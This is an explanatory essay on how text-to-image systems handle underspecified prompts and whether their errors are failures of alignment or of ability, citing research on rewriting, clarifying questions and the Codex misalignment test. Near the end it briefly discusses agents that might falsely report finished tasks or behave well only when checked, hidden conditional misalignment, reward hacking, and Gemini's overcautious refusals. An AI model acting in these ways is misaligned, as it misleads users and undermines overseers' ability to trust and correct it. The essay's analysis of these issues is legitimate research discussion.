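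A user can settle whether "Mustang" means the car or the horse with one short answer. Details the prompt leaves open are harder to settle by asking, because there is no end to them and users can't state a preference they haven't formed yet.

### Why a longer prompt is not enough

No prompt can fix every detail of a picture. A 512 by 512 picture has 786,432 colour values. If each one can either stay the same or change by one level, there are about $10^{236{,}740}$ versions of the same photograph. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows only $10^{500}$ different 100-word prompts, which is too few to give each version its own prompt. Users don't need that much precision, because the versions all look identical.

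Prompts also leave out visual details. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) lists the position of the light, the texture of a carpet, the height of the camera and which side of the car the steering wheel is on. Some details are so obvious that no one would think to mention them, such as the knife in an image of "a monkey cutting a cake".

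*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete prompt to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts and therefore useless. A good prompt gives only the essentials, but these depend on the picture's purpose. In a picture of a family having breakfast, the kind of wood in the table hardly matters, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

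When a prompt leaves out something the user wants, a system can fill in a default, offer several pictures, rewrite the prompt or ask the user.

### Filling in a default

A model with no special method for handling incomplete prompts still fills in every detail the prompt leaves out, usually with whatever its training made most likely. This requires no effort from the user and often works well. But users can't see these defaults, which can change when the model is changed.

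Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, studied what happens when a developer replaces a slow model with a faster version that needs only a few denoising steps. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car", which don't mention a colour, and had a vision-language model name the main colour of each object. To compare the two models, they used the total variation distance:

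$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert P_{\text{slow}}(k) - P_{\text{fast}}(k)\rvert$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of pictures with colour $k$. Suppose the slow model's cars are 50 percent grey, 30 percent blue and 20 percent red, and the fast model's are 30, 25 and 45 percent. The differences are 20, 5 and 25 points, and half their sum is 25 points, or 0.25. A quarter of the cars would have to change colour for the two sets to match. Two batches from the same model also differ by chance, so Yin and colleagues subtracted an estimate of that difference.

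Researchers tested 14 pairs of models on 48 kinds of object, with four prompts per object and 64 pictures per prompt from each model. The adjusted colour distance ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Two fast versions of SDXL produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while a fast version of FLUX did the opposite. None of these pictures is wrong, so tests that grade pictures one at a time miss the change. Changes in each of five common measures of quality, preference and variety explained less than 5 percent of the variation in colour shift between objects.

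Naming a colour in the prompt removed 74 to 90 percent of the difference in the five pairs where Yin and colleagues tried it. Human labels for 1,000 pictures ranked six of the pairs in nearly the same order as the automatic labels. Background and lighting shifted less than colour, and the result for viewpoint was inconclusive. Much of the overall shift also overlaps with the loss of variety common in fast models. The slow model is only a point of comparison, and its defaults may be no better.

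Naming the detail doesn't always work, though. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that Qwen-Image draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When they asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every picture they sampled.

Each of 1,831 scenes had three prompts: one that left an attribute open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for the opposite. With the attribute open, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52 percent of pictures and the opposite in 5 percent. These figures are not typical of ordinary prompts, because the scenes were selected from 4,705 as the ones where the model leaned towards the stereotype. In scenes where all three of its pictures for the open prompt showed the stereotype, it followed 97 percent of requests for the stereotype but only 54 percent of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it drew the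 stereotype 31 percent of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 are much stronger models, but their stereotype scores on the open prompts were close to Qwen-Image's.

### Offering several pictures

In one alternative, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings of the prompt, so "a boss" would produce pictures of different people. They also consider keeping the picture as vague as the words, for instance by drawing the boss as a stick figure or from behind. This approach can hide a face, but it's hard to draw something that could equally be a horse or a car.

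Two pictures are enough for the Mustang. But if a prompt leaves five details open and each has three reasonable values, there are 243 combinations, and four pictures show very few of them. Someone also has to decide which differences the pictures should cover. Models tuned on a reward tend to produce similar pictures for the same prompt, so a user who asks for four may get the same default four times.

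Showing a range can also be a mistake when the prompt implies something specific. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that the tool had produced images that misrepresented the race of historical figures.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

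By Raghavan's own standard, a prompt that names a specific type of person, or a particular cultural or historical context, should produce an accurate picture. A historical setting often implies who was there, but Google's default treated this as unspecified and added variety the user hadn't asked for. The reverse happened in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, where a stereotyped default overrode requests for something else.

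### Rewriting the prompt

Raghavan attributes the Gemini failure to tuning and doesn't say whether the system also rewrote prompts. Rewriting carries a similar risk, because a language model adds details that the user never sees. Rewriting is now common because it makes pictures better. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) measured the share of a prompt's requirements that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met with and without a rewriter. On prompts that only needed more detail, the share rose from 69.3 to 72.1 percent with the rewriter. On prompts where the model had to work out something unstated, it rose from 37.7 to 50.8 percent, so the model could meet requirements that it had missed when given the short prompts. Generation took 1.64 times as long with the rewriter.

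One of their prompts is "a cherry tree in winter". The plain model drew spring blossoms. The rewritten prompt specified bare branches and no blossoms, which winter implies, but it also added snow, a quiet landscape and possibly an overcast sky. Someone who wanted a bare tree on a bright day would have to notice the additions and ask again. A benchmark that checks only what the prompt requires would not count the snow as an error.

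A rewriter can also correct a default, but only if it identifies the right default. Dai and colleagues tried both rewriting prompts and adjusting the encoded prompts to reduce stereotypes in pictures from open prompts. When they supplied the stereotype that each prompt evokes, the best versions raised a combined score for bias and prompt match by up to 9.5 points. When the system had to look up the stereotype itself, the gain was at most 2.9 points.

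Developers can limit what a rewriter adds. The instructions for *Lens* forbid the rewriter to change the objects, attributes, actions or setting the user described. It may add details only to make the picture concrete and coherent, and it should leave an already detailed prompt almost unchanged. T2I-Copilot lets the user choose among three levels of freedom, from keeping strictly to the input to enriching it independently. Ban and colleagues used strict, neutral and open labels in training for a similar purpose, but a language model assigns them.

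Commercial systems disclose rewriting to different degrees. According to OpenAI's documentation, the language model that calls the image tool automatically revises the prompt, and developers can read the new version in the "revised_prompt" field. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that rewriting is on by default for Imagen 4 and that developers can turn it off, but Google returns the rewritten text only if the original has fewer than 30 words. In both cases, app users see this information only if the developers pass it on.

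Future systems may have no rewritten text to disclose. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion's text encoder to produce the effect of a rewrite directly from the short prompt:

1. A language model rewrites each training prompt once, in advance.
2. At each denoising step, the image network predicts a direction from the short prompt and another from the rewrite. Training adjusts the text encoder to bring the first closer to the second, and leaves the image network unchanged.
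3. A second loss trains spare positions after the prompt to hold the encodings of the words that the rewrite added, such as "bare" and "branches".

The new encoder matched the rewriter on prompts that only needed more detail and got 41 percent of the rewriter's gain on harder ones. It added almost no time per picture. The snow would still appear in the picture, but the user would have no revised prompt that mentioned it.

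### Asking the user

The remaining option is to ask the user. *T2I-Copilot* can ask the user its questions or have a language model answer them. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) had already tested resolving ambiguous prompts by asking a clarifying question or by describing possible scenes for the user to choose from. Asking avoids guesswork but takes the user's time, so a system has to choose its questions well.

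*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, from February 2026, treats this as a problem of updating beliefs. Its system, APE, keeps a list of what it knows about the picture and has a language model imagine many complete versions of what the user might want. The share of versions with a particular feature serves as the probability that the user wants it. For each possible question $q$, the system computes

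$$\text{gain}(q) = -\alpha_q\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $\alpha_q$ is the importance of the feature. The rest of the formula is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is already certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely.

Suppose a user types "an app icon for hiking". With invented probabilities and base-2 logarithms, three possible questions might compare like this:

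| Question | Probabilities of the answers | Entropy | Importance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main object: mountain, boots, backpack or trail? | 25% each | 2.00 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Style: flat or photographic? | 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Rock texture: one of four? | 25% each | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The system asks about the main object. The style matters almost as much, but the system can already predict it, and the rock texture is uncertain but unimportant. The user sees a sample picture for each answer and clicks on one. If they choose the mountain, the language model generates a new set of versions that all have a mountain, and the system recomputes the gains. It may now be worth asking about snow on the peak, but the colour of the bootlaces no longer matters.

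In a study of 128 people doing design tasks such as logos and interiors, half used APE and half wrote prompts by hand. APE scored 21.8 out of 28 across four ratings of how well the system helped people get what they had in mind, compared with 18.2 for writing prompts. The two groups reported similar workloads. APE's users found only 53 percent of the questions useful, and some complained that there were too many or wished they could skip one.

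Most of the benefit may come from asking the user questions, rather than from the formula for choosing them. In a separate test, language models played the users on 29 design tasks. Similarity to the target picture was 0.471 with the original prompt and 0.513 after automatic rewriting. It rose to 0.596 when a language model chose the questions without the formula, and to 0.613 with APE.

### Learning which questions to ask

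In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions. They define the value of a question $a$, after a conversation $h$, as

$$V(a\mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is the description sent to the image model, and $U$ is that description's worth to the user. The value of asking is the highest expected $U$ after the user answers, minus the highest expected $U$ without asking.

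Suppose the table in the furniture catalogue is equally likely to be oak or white, and getting it right is worth 0.8. Guessing yields 0.4 on average and asking yields 0.8, so the question is worth 0.4. If the food is equally uncertain but getting it right is worth only 0.1, asking about it is worth 0.05. If the table were 95 percent likely to be oak, guessing oak would yield 0.76 on average, so the question would be worth only 0.04.

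A real assistant doesn't know these numbers. The researchers therefore built a training environment in which the program knows what the user wants and the assistant doesn't:

1. A language model splits a very detailed description of a photograph into separate details.
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of them, and a language model turns the rest into a short, natural request.
3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, sees only this request. It asks one question for each hidden detail, without being told how many there are.
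4. Another language model plays the user. It has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
5. The assistant writes a final description. The reward is the share of hidden details that a judge model finds in it.
6. The assistant has 32 conversations about each request, and training makes its behaviour in the conversations with above-average rewards more likely.

If four details are missing and a conversation recovers three, the reward is 0.75. If the group's average reward is 0.5, that conversation's advantage is 0.25, because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

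With simulated users who answered every question, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2 percent. When neither could ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8 percent and the trained one 13.6 percent, so training had improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. When the trained assistant could choose when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't improve its results with impatient users.

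Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half of the initial prompts had at least 74 words, but participants' answers still added details missing from the prompts.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
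|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain compares the picture from the final description with one from the participant's initial prompt, using cosine similarity. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large as the untrained model's, and it asked fewer questions and took less time. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Both gains are small, and the study didn't measure whether people were more satisfied with the pictures. The study compared the trained assistant only with the same small model before training, so it is unclear how a leading chatbot would have done.

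Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so the study tests whether questions can recover details that a user already knows, not whether they help someone decide what they want.

### Wishes that form along the way

The APE study gives some evidence about undecided users, because its participants chose their own designs. One began with a 21-word prompt for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. After six rounds of pictures and questions, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, bold pop art and lights under the bed. The researchers describe these as preferences that the participant discovered by comparing pictures. But the participant may also have got the ideas from the options, and it's impossible to tell which happened from a record of clicks. With different options, the same person might have ended up with a different bedroom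 and liked it just as much.

Many people work without such a system and revise the prompt until the picture looks right. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends refining one thing at a time and checking each result. This works best when each revision leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but current editing models still drift over many edits.

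## Is a wrong picture a failure of alignment or of ability?

A user asks for "a red cube left of a blue ball" and gets the cube on the right. Image researchers call this misalignment, but some language model researchers would call it a mistake. Whether it counts as misalignment depends on which of several definitions of alignment they use.

### Four definitions and one misplaced cube

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives the broadest definition of alignment, which is acting in accordance with the user's intention. This includes both explicit instructions and unstated expectations, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. The cube fails this standard, whatever caused the error. The paper also calls the training objective misaligned, because predicting the next word of a web page differs from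 following instructions helpfully and safely. The denoising loss has a similar problem, since it rewards resemblance to training pictures.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The misplaced cube is harmless but not very helpful. Even so, they ask only for a "clear attempt" at the task, and a picture with the right objects and colours might qualify. Honesty matters only if something makes a claim about the picture. An image model alone makes none, but a chatbot that adds "here is your cube on the left" is giving false information. (One of the example prompts behind GenOlympiad, the test of very hard prompts, asks for a mock screenshot of this kind of failure. A chatbot announces a hand with exactly five fingers, above a picture of a hand with six.)

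The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition is narrower. He told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. His typical bad case is an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, for instance by pursuing paperclips when people want to flourish. An illustrator who wants to please a client but mixes up left and right is not misaligned in this sense. Askell and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that an agent that fully shares someone's desires can still fail them through a mistaken belief or a lack of ability. Most image errors therefore fall outside Christiano's definition unless the model is trying to do something else, and it is hard to say what, if anything, an image model is trying to do.

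*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes OpenAI's programming model Codex, raises this difficulty about language models and proposes conditions that an experiment can check. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both:

- outputting A
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B

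A model that meets these conditions is misaligned, but one that doesn't may still be misaligned in some other way. Under this test, the misplaced cube counts as misalignment if the model could have put it on the left and could detect that the user wanted it there.

### What should the picture match?

Another question is what a model should align with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several possible goals. Suppose someone uploads a portrait for a dating profile and types "make me look better". The goals could lead to different pictures:

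- Instructions. Any more attractive face would do, even one that no longer looks like the user.
- Intentions. The user probably means the same face, slightly fresher.
- Revealed preferences. If the user keeps choosing the most heavily retouched version, the model should retouch heavily.
- Interests. The user may be better off with a photograph that a date will recognise.
- Values. The people who see the profile matter too, and a misleading portrait could be unfair to them.

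Gabriel warns against following instructions too literally, citing King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. A literal image model might leave the knife out of "a monkey cutting a cake" because the prompt doesn't mention one. Revealed preferences are not a safe guide either, because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, they can be underspecified, misinformed or harmful, and can adapt to circumstances. Preference tuning in image models usually relies on revealed preferences, often those of people other than the user.

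Gabriel also separates the technical question of how to make a system do what it should from the normative question of what it should do. The cube raises only the technical question, since nobody disputes where it belongs. The portrait also raises the normative one, because making the model more capable would not settle how much it should retouch the picture.

### Could the model have done better?

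The Codex researchers used 158 programming problems and wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 of them. Before each new problem, they showed the model three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, so it could have written better code. Telling it to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions grew with the size of the model. This fits a model that learned to continue text in the style of what came before. The buggy examples may instead have confused Codex, which would make this a problem of ability, but the researchers thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in its training data.

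A similar experiment could test whether an image model distinguishes left from right. Researchers would request 100 pictures of a cube to the left of a ball and 100 of a cube to the right. If about half the cubes are on the left in both sets, the model is ignoring the direction. If 80 are on the left in the first set and 20 in the second, it can distinguish the requests, though not reliably.

Showing that a model can produce the right picture is harder. The Codex paper counts a model as capable if it succeeds after better prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used, or changes to its internals. But the technique must bring out an ability the model already has rather than add a new one.

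Some earlier experiments with image models come close to meeting this requirement. For some models, repeating a short prompt several times improved the picture, although the repetition added no information. Baek and colleagues' steering method more than doubled FLUX.1-Dev's success with six objects, so the model could evidently draw more of them than it normally does. But random changes also helped, so the result is weaker evidence of why the model left objects out.

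### What does a rewritten prompt add?

Rewriting a prompt can produce a much larger improvement, but it may add information. Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the GenOlympiad prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The strict score, which requires everything in the picture to be right, rose from 14.9 to 33.0. They also ran the original prompts a second time and, separately, had GPT-5.6 Sol draw the pictures itself by writing code. These are some of the strict scores:

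| Tasks | Original prompt | Original prompt, second run | Rewritten prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 10.4 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 25.6 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 10.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 12.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All nine kinds | 14.9 | 14.2 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

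Much of the gain probably comes from the rewriter's own reasoning. For example, one prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives add up to 131, and put those numbers in the new prompt. A correct picture would then show that GPT-Image-2.5 can draw the dice it is told to draw, but not that it could have worked out the numbers itself. Another prompt asks for twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". If the rewriter writes the poem, the image model only has to copy it.

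The scores fit this explanation. The largest gains were in latent computation, where the prompt doesn't state the answer, and in text fidelity. If all nine kinds had the same number of tasks, these two would account for just over half the total gain. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 scored close to GPT-5.6 Sol on both, when Sol drew the pictures itself. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, raised the overall score only to 15.1, so rewording alone was not enough.

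Hu and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They told the language model that proposed tasks to avoid pictures that words could fully describe, because a language model could work out the result and put it in the prompt. They also gave it a way to check what made a task difficult. If supplying the withheld number made the task easy, the task tested arithmetic. A similar check could separate the two abilities in the rewriting experiment. Researchers could give the image model only the answer, in plain words, and compare the resulting picture with the one produced from the full rewrite.

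The gain in quantity and precision may better reflect GPT-Image-2.5's own abilities, because many of these prompts already state the number. But a rewriter could still help by planning the picture, for instance by arranging 35 objects in five rows of seven.

On spatial tasks, rewriting lowered the strict score from 18.4 to 12.5. This is weak evidence of harm, because the strict score without rewriting was only 16.5 on the second run, and the relaxed score, which gives partial credit, barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. On symbolic systems, another kind of task, two runs with the same prompts differed by 7 points. This rewriter brought out no hidden spatial ability, so a lack of ability is the more likely explanation. It isn't proven, because a different prompt or some tuning might bring that ability out.

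*T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) found a similar pattern with Qwen-Image. On tasks about idioms, its pictures from the original prompts scored 95.3 for quality but 59.0 for reasoning. Rewriting the prompts raised the reasoning score to 83.4. On tasks about particular entities, it raised the reasoning score from 51.8 to 80.8. The benchmark scores lettering separately because a model can plan a suitable design and still misspell the words. On design tasks, Qwen-Image scored 81.2 for reasoning and 58.0 for lettering.

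The answer also depends on what counts as the model. GPT-Image-2.5 alone may be unable to work out the dice, but OpenAI also has GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two together can do much more. If a service has access to both but sends the user's prompt straight to the image model, the service has an ability it doesn't use. The same picture could then count as a failure of ability for the image model and, by the Codex test, a failure of alignment for the service.

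### What do tuning and selection show?

Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, offers better evidence because no language model supplies the answer. Tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63 to 95 percent and made the model nearly perfect on position. The model learned from its own pictures, so at first training could only reinforce successes it could already produce. The untuned model therefore probably had much of the ability required for short prompts about position.

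InstructGPT had shown something similar. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so size can hardly have been GPT-3's main problem. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The examples brought out abilities that GPT-3 didn't show with plain prompts. Among image models, the tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored higher on GenEval than the larger, untuned version, which scored about 70 percent. This comparison is less convincing because the tuning used GenEval's own detector as the reward.

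Tuning can also create new abilities. Black and colleagues' tuned model learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike, which it had never been able to do before. The Codex paper would count fine-tuning as evidence of ability only if it brought out an ability the model already had, and no one has a reliable way to distinguish that from new learning. If any skill a model can gain with a little training counts as one it already had, many ordinary gaps in training count as failures of alignment.

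Choosing the best of many pictures avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a single picture from the model tuned with Flow-GRPO was only slightly more likely to be correct than the best of 16 from the untuned version. The untuned model can therefore produce many of the right pictures, but not consistently.

But some of those successes may be luck. If each picture has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of 16 is right is

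$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If each picture independently has a probability $p = 0.1$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of 16 is correct is 81 percent. A model that drew both objects but placed them at random would put the cube on the left half the time, so it would almost always produce at least one correct picture among 16. That wouldn't show that it understood the word "left", so researchers would also need to check whether the cube moves when the prompt asks for the right. Selecting a picture also relies on a second model's judgment, much as rewriting the prompt relies on a second model's reasoning.

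### Failures that look like Codex's

Some image errors are more like Codex's, because the model seems to follow a habit from training instead of a clear request. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt for a novelty compass whose red needle points south. The prompt explains this rule and states that the needle must point towards the sun, but image models still tend to draw it pointing away, as on an ordinary compass. The prompt requires no calculation, and drawing the needle in the other direction is presumably no harder.

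Stereotypes can have a similar effect. In the *IMPLICIT-Bench* study, when Qwen-Image was asked for the opposite of a stereotype it drew by default, it complied only about half the time. Since it often succeeded, it could at least partly tell these requests from requests for the stereotype. Its failures may still come from scenes where it lacks the ability, so the Codex test would have to be applied to each scene separately.

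The models that made pretty pictures when the prompt asked for ugly ones are another candidate. FLUX.1-dev followed such prompts better before one kind of preference tuning than after it, so the tuning must have either suppressed the ability or removed it. If a little more training restored the ugly pictures, suppression would be more likely than removal. Guo and colleagues, who studied these models, didn't try this.

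The Codex researchers looked for problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable. By that standard, missing objects and misplaced cubes look mainly like problems of ability. On GenEval's original prompts, scores from human raters more than doubled between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Stereotypes have persisted. The much stronger GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 scored about the same as Qwen-Image on prompts that didn't specify the stereotyped attribute. This comparison is rough because the newer models also had different data and tuning.

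### What the two fields share

Researchers in both fields train models on imperfect measures of what people want. Gabriel's example is an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Image models that oversaturate colours because it earns a higher score from a reward model have the same problem.

They also raise similar questions about whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and acknowledged that their method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than with "human values". In a preliminary test, people who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, but this doesn't show how well the model would serve broader groups. The annotators for HPSv3, the image reward model, were also a narrow group.

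Askell and colleagues want a helpful assistant to ask for missing details when a request is unclear and to redirect ill-informed requests. Some image systems now similarly ask which picture the user has in mind. Both kinds of model also need to refuse some requests without refusing too many. Askell and colleagues note that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the setting, so one fixed list of forbidden content is unlikely to suit everyone.

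Tuning can also damage other abilities, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests, and they reduced the decline by mixing some of the original training into the reinforcement learning. Image models can similarly lose variety or realism when they are tuned.

Deception and hidden goals are much harder to find in a plain image generator than in a language-model agent, which can make claims about its work, use tools and act over many steps. Such an agent could report that it had finished a task when it hadn't, or behave well only when it expected a check. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) raised the concern that training with human feedback might align models only "on the surface" and leave harmful tendencies that appear in subtler situations. *Conditional misalignment*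 (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

An image generator can also behave differently with unusual prompts, and its pictures can deceive people. But it returns only a picture and makes no claims about what it has done. The wrong counts and colours in the experiments can be explained without a hidden goal.

Failures of alignment and ability are harder to tell apart when a language model runs the image generator. The language model may rewrite the prompt, choose among the results and tell the user that the picture is correct. Concerns about honesty and hidden goals then apply to the language model, even if the image generator is unchanged.

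### Should they use the same word?

Language-model developers now interpret intent broadly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that the company's models should go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec bases this on five values: following people's intent faithfully, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation. Users direct the model's work only within limits set by developers and OpenAI, and a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its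 Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

This is much broader than the 2023 survey's definition for image models, in which users express intent mainly through text, boxes and pictures. The Spec also lists avoiding harm as a separate value, so a flyer full of hate symbols can violate it even if the flyer is exactly what the user wanted.

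The best argument for using the word "alignment" for both image and language models is that both fields have the same basic problem. A model learns to imitate its training data, users want something else, and developers use human judgments to try to close the gap. Methods such as DPO and GRPO have moved from one field to the other, along with their weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses are easier to see in images, since anyone can notice that every picture has turned orange, while a subtle bias in written answers may take careful study to find. A shared word also suits products in which one system reads the request, draws the picture and discusses it with the user.

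The argument against calling a wrong picture a failure of alignment is that the word then covers almost any improvement. A better text encoder, more accurate captions and a larger network can all raise an "alignment" score, even if they only add ability. Someone who knows the term from work on AI safety might take a higher GenEval score as evidence that a model is safer or has better goals, when it only means that more pictures contain the right objects in the right places and colours. People who mostly see the word applied to errors such as drawing the wrong number of apples may also take concerns about agents that deceive their users less seriously than they should.

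More specific terms avoid much of this confusion. "Prompt adherence" describes the misplaced cube without suggesting a cause. Calling an error "misalignment" in the narrower sense would require evidence that the model could have drawn the right picture and could tell that the user wanted it. The Flow-GRPO results come fairly close to providing that evidence for the cube, at least with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For the 23 dice, there is so far no good evidence that GPT-Image-2.5 could have worked out the numbers on its own.
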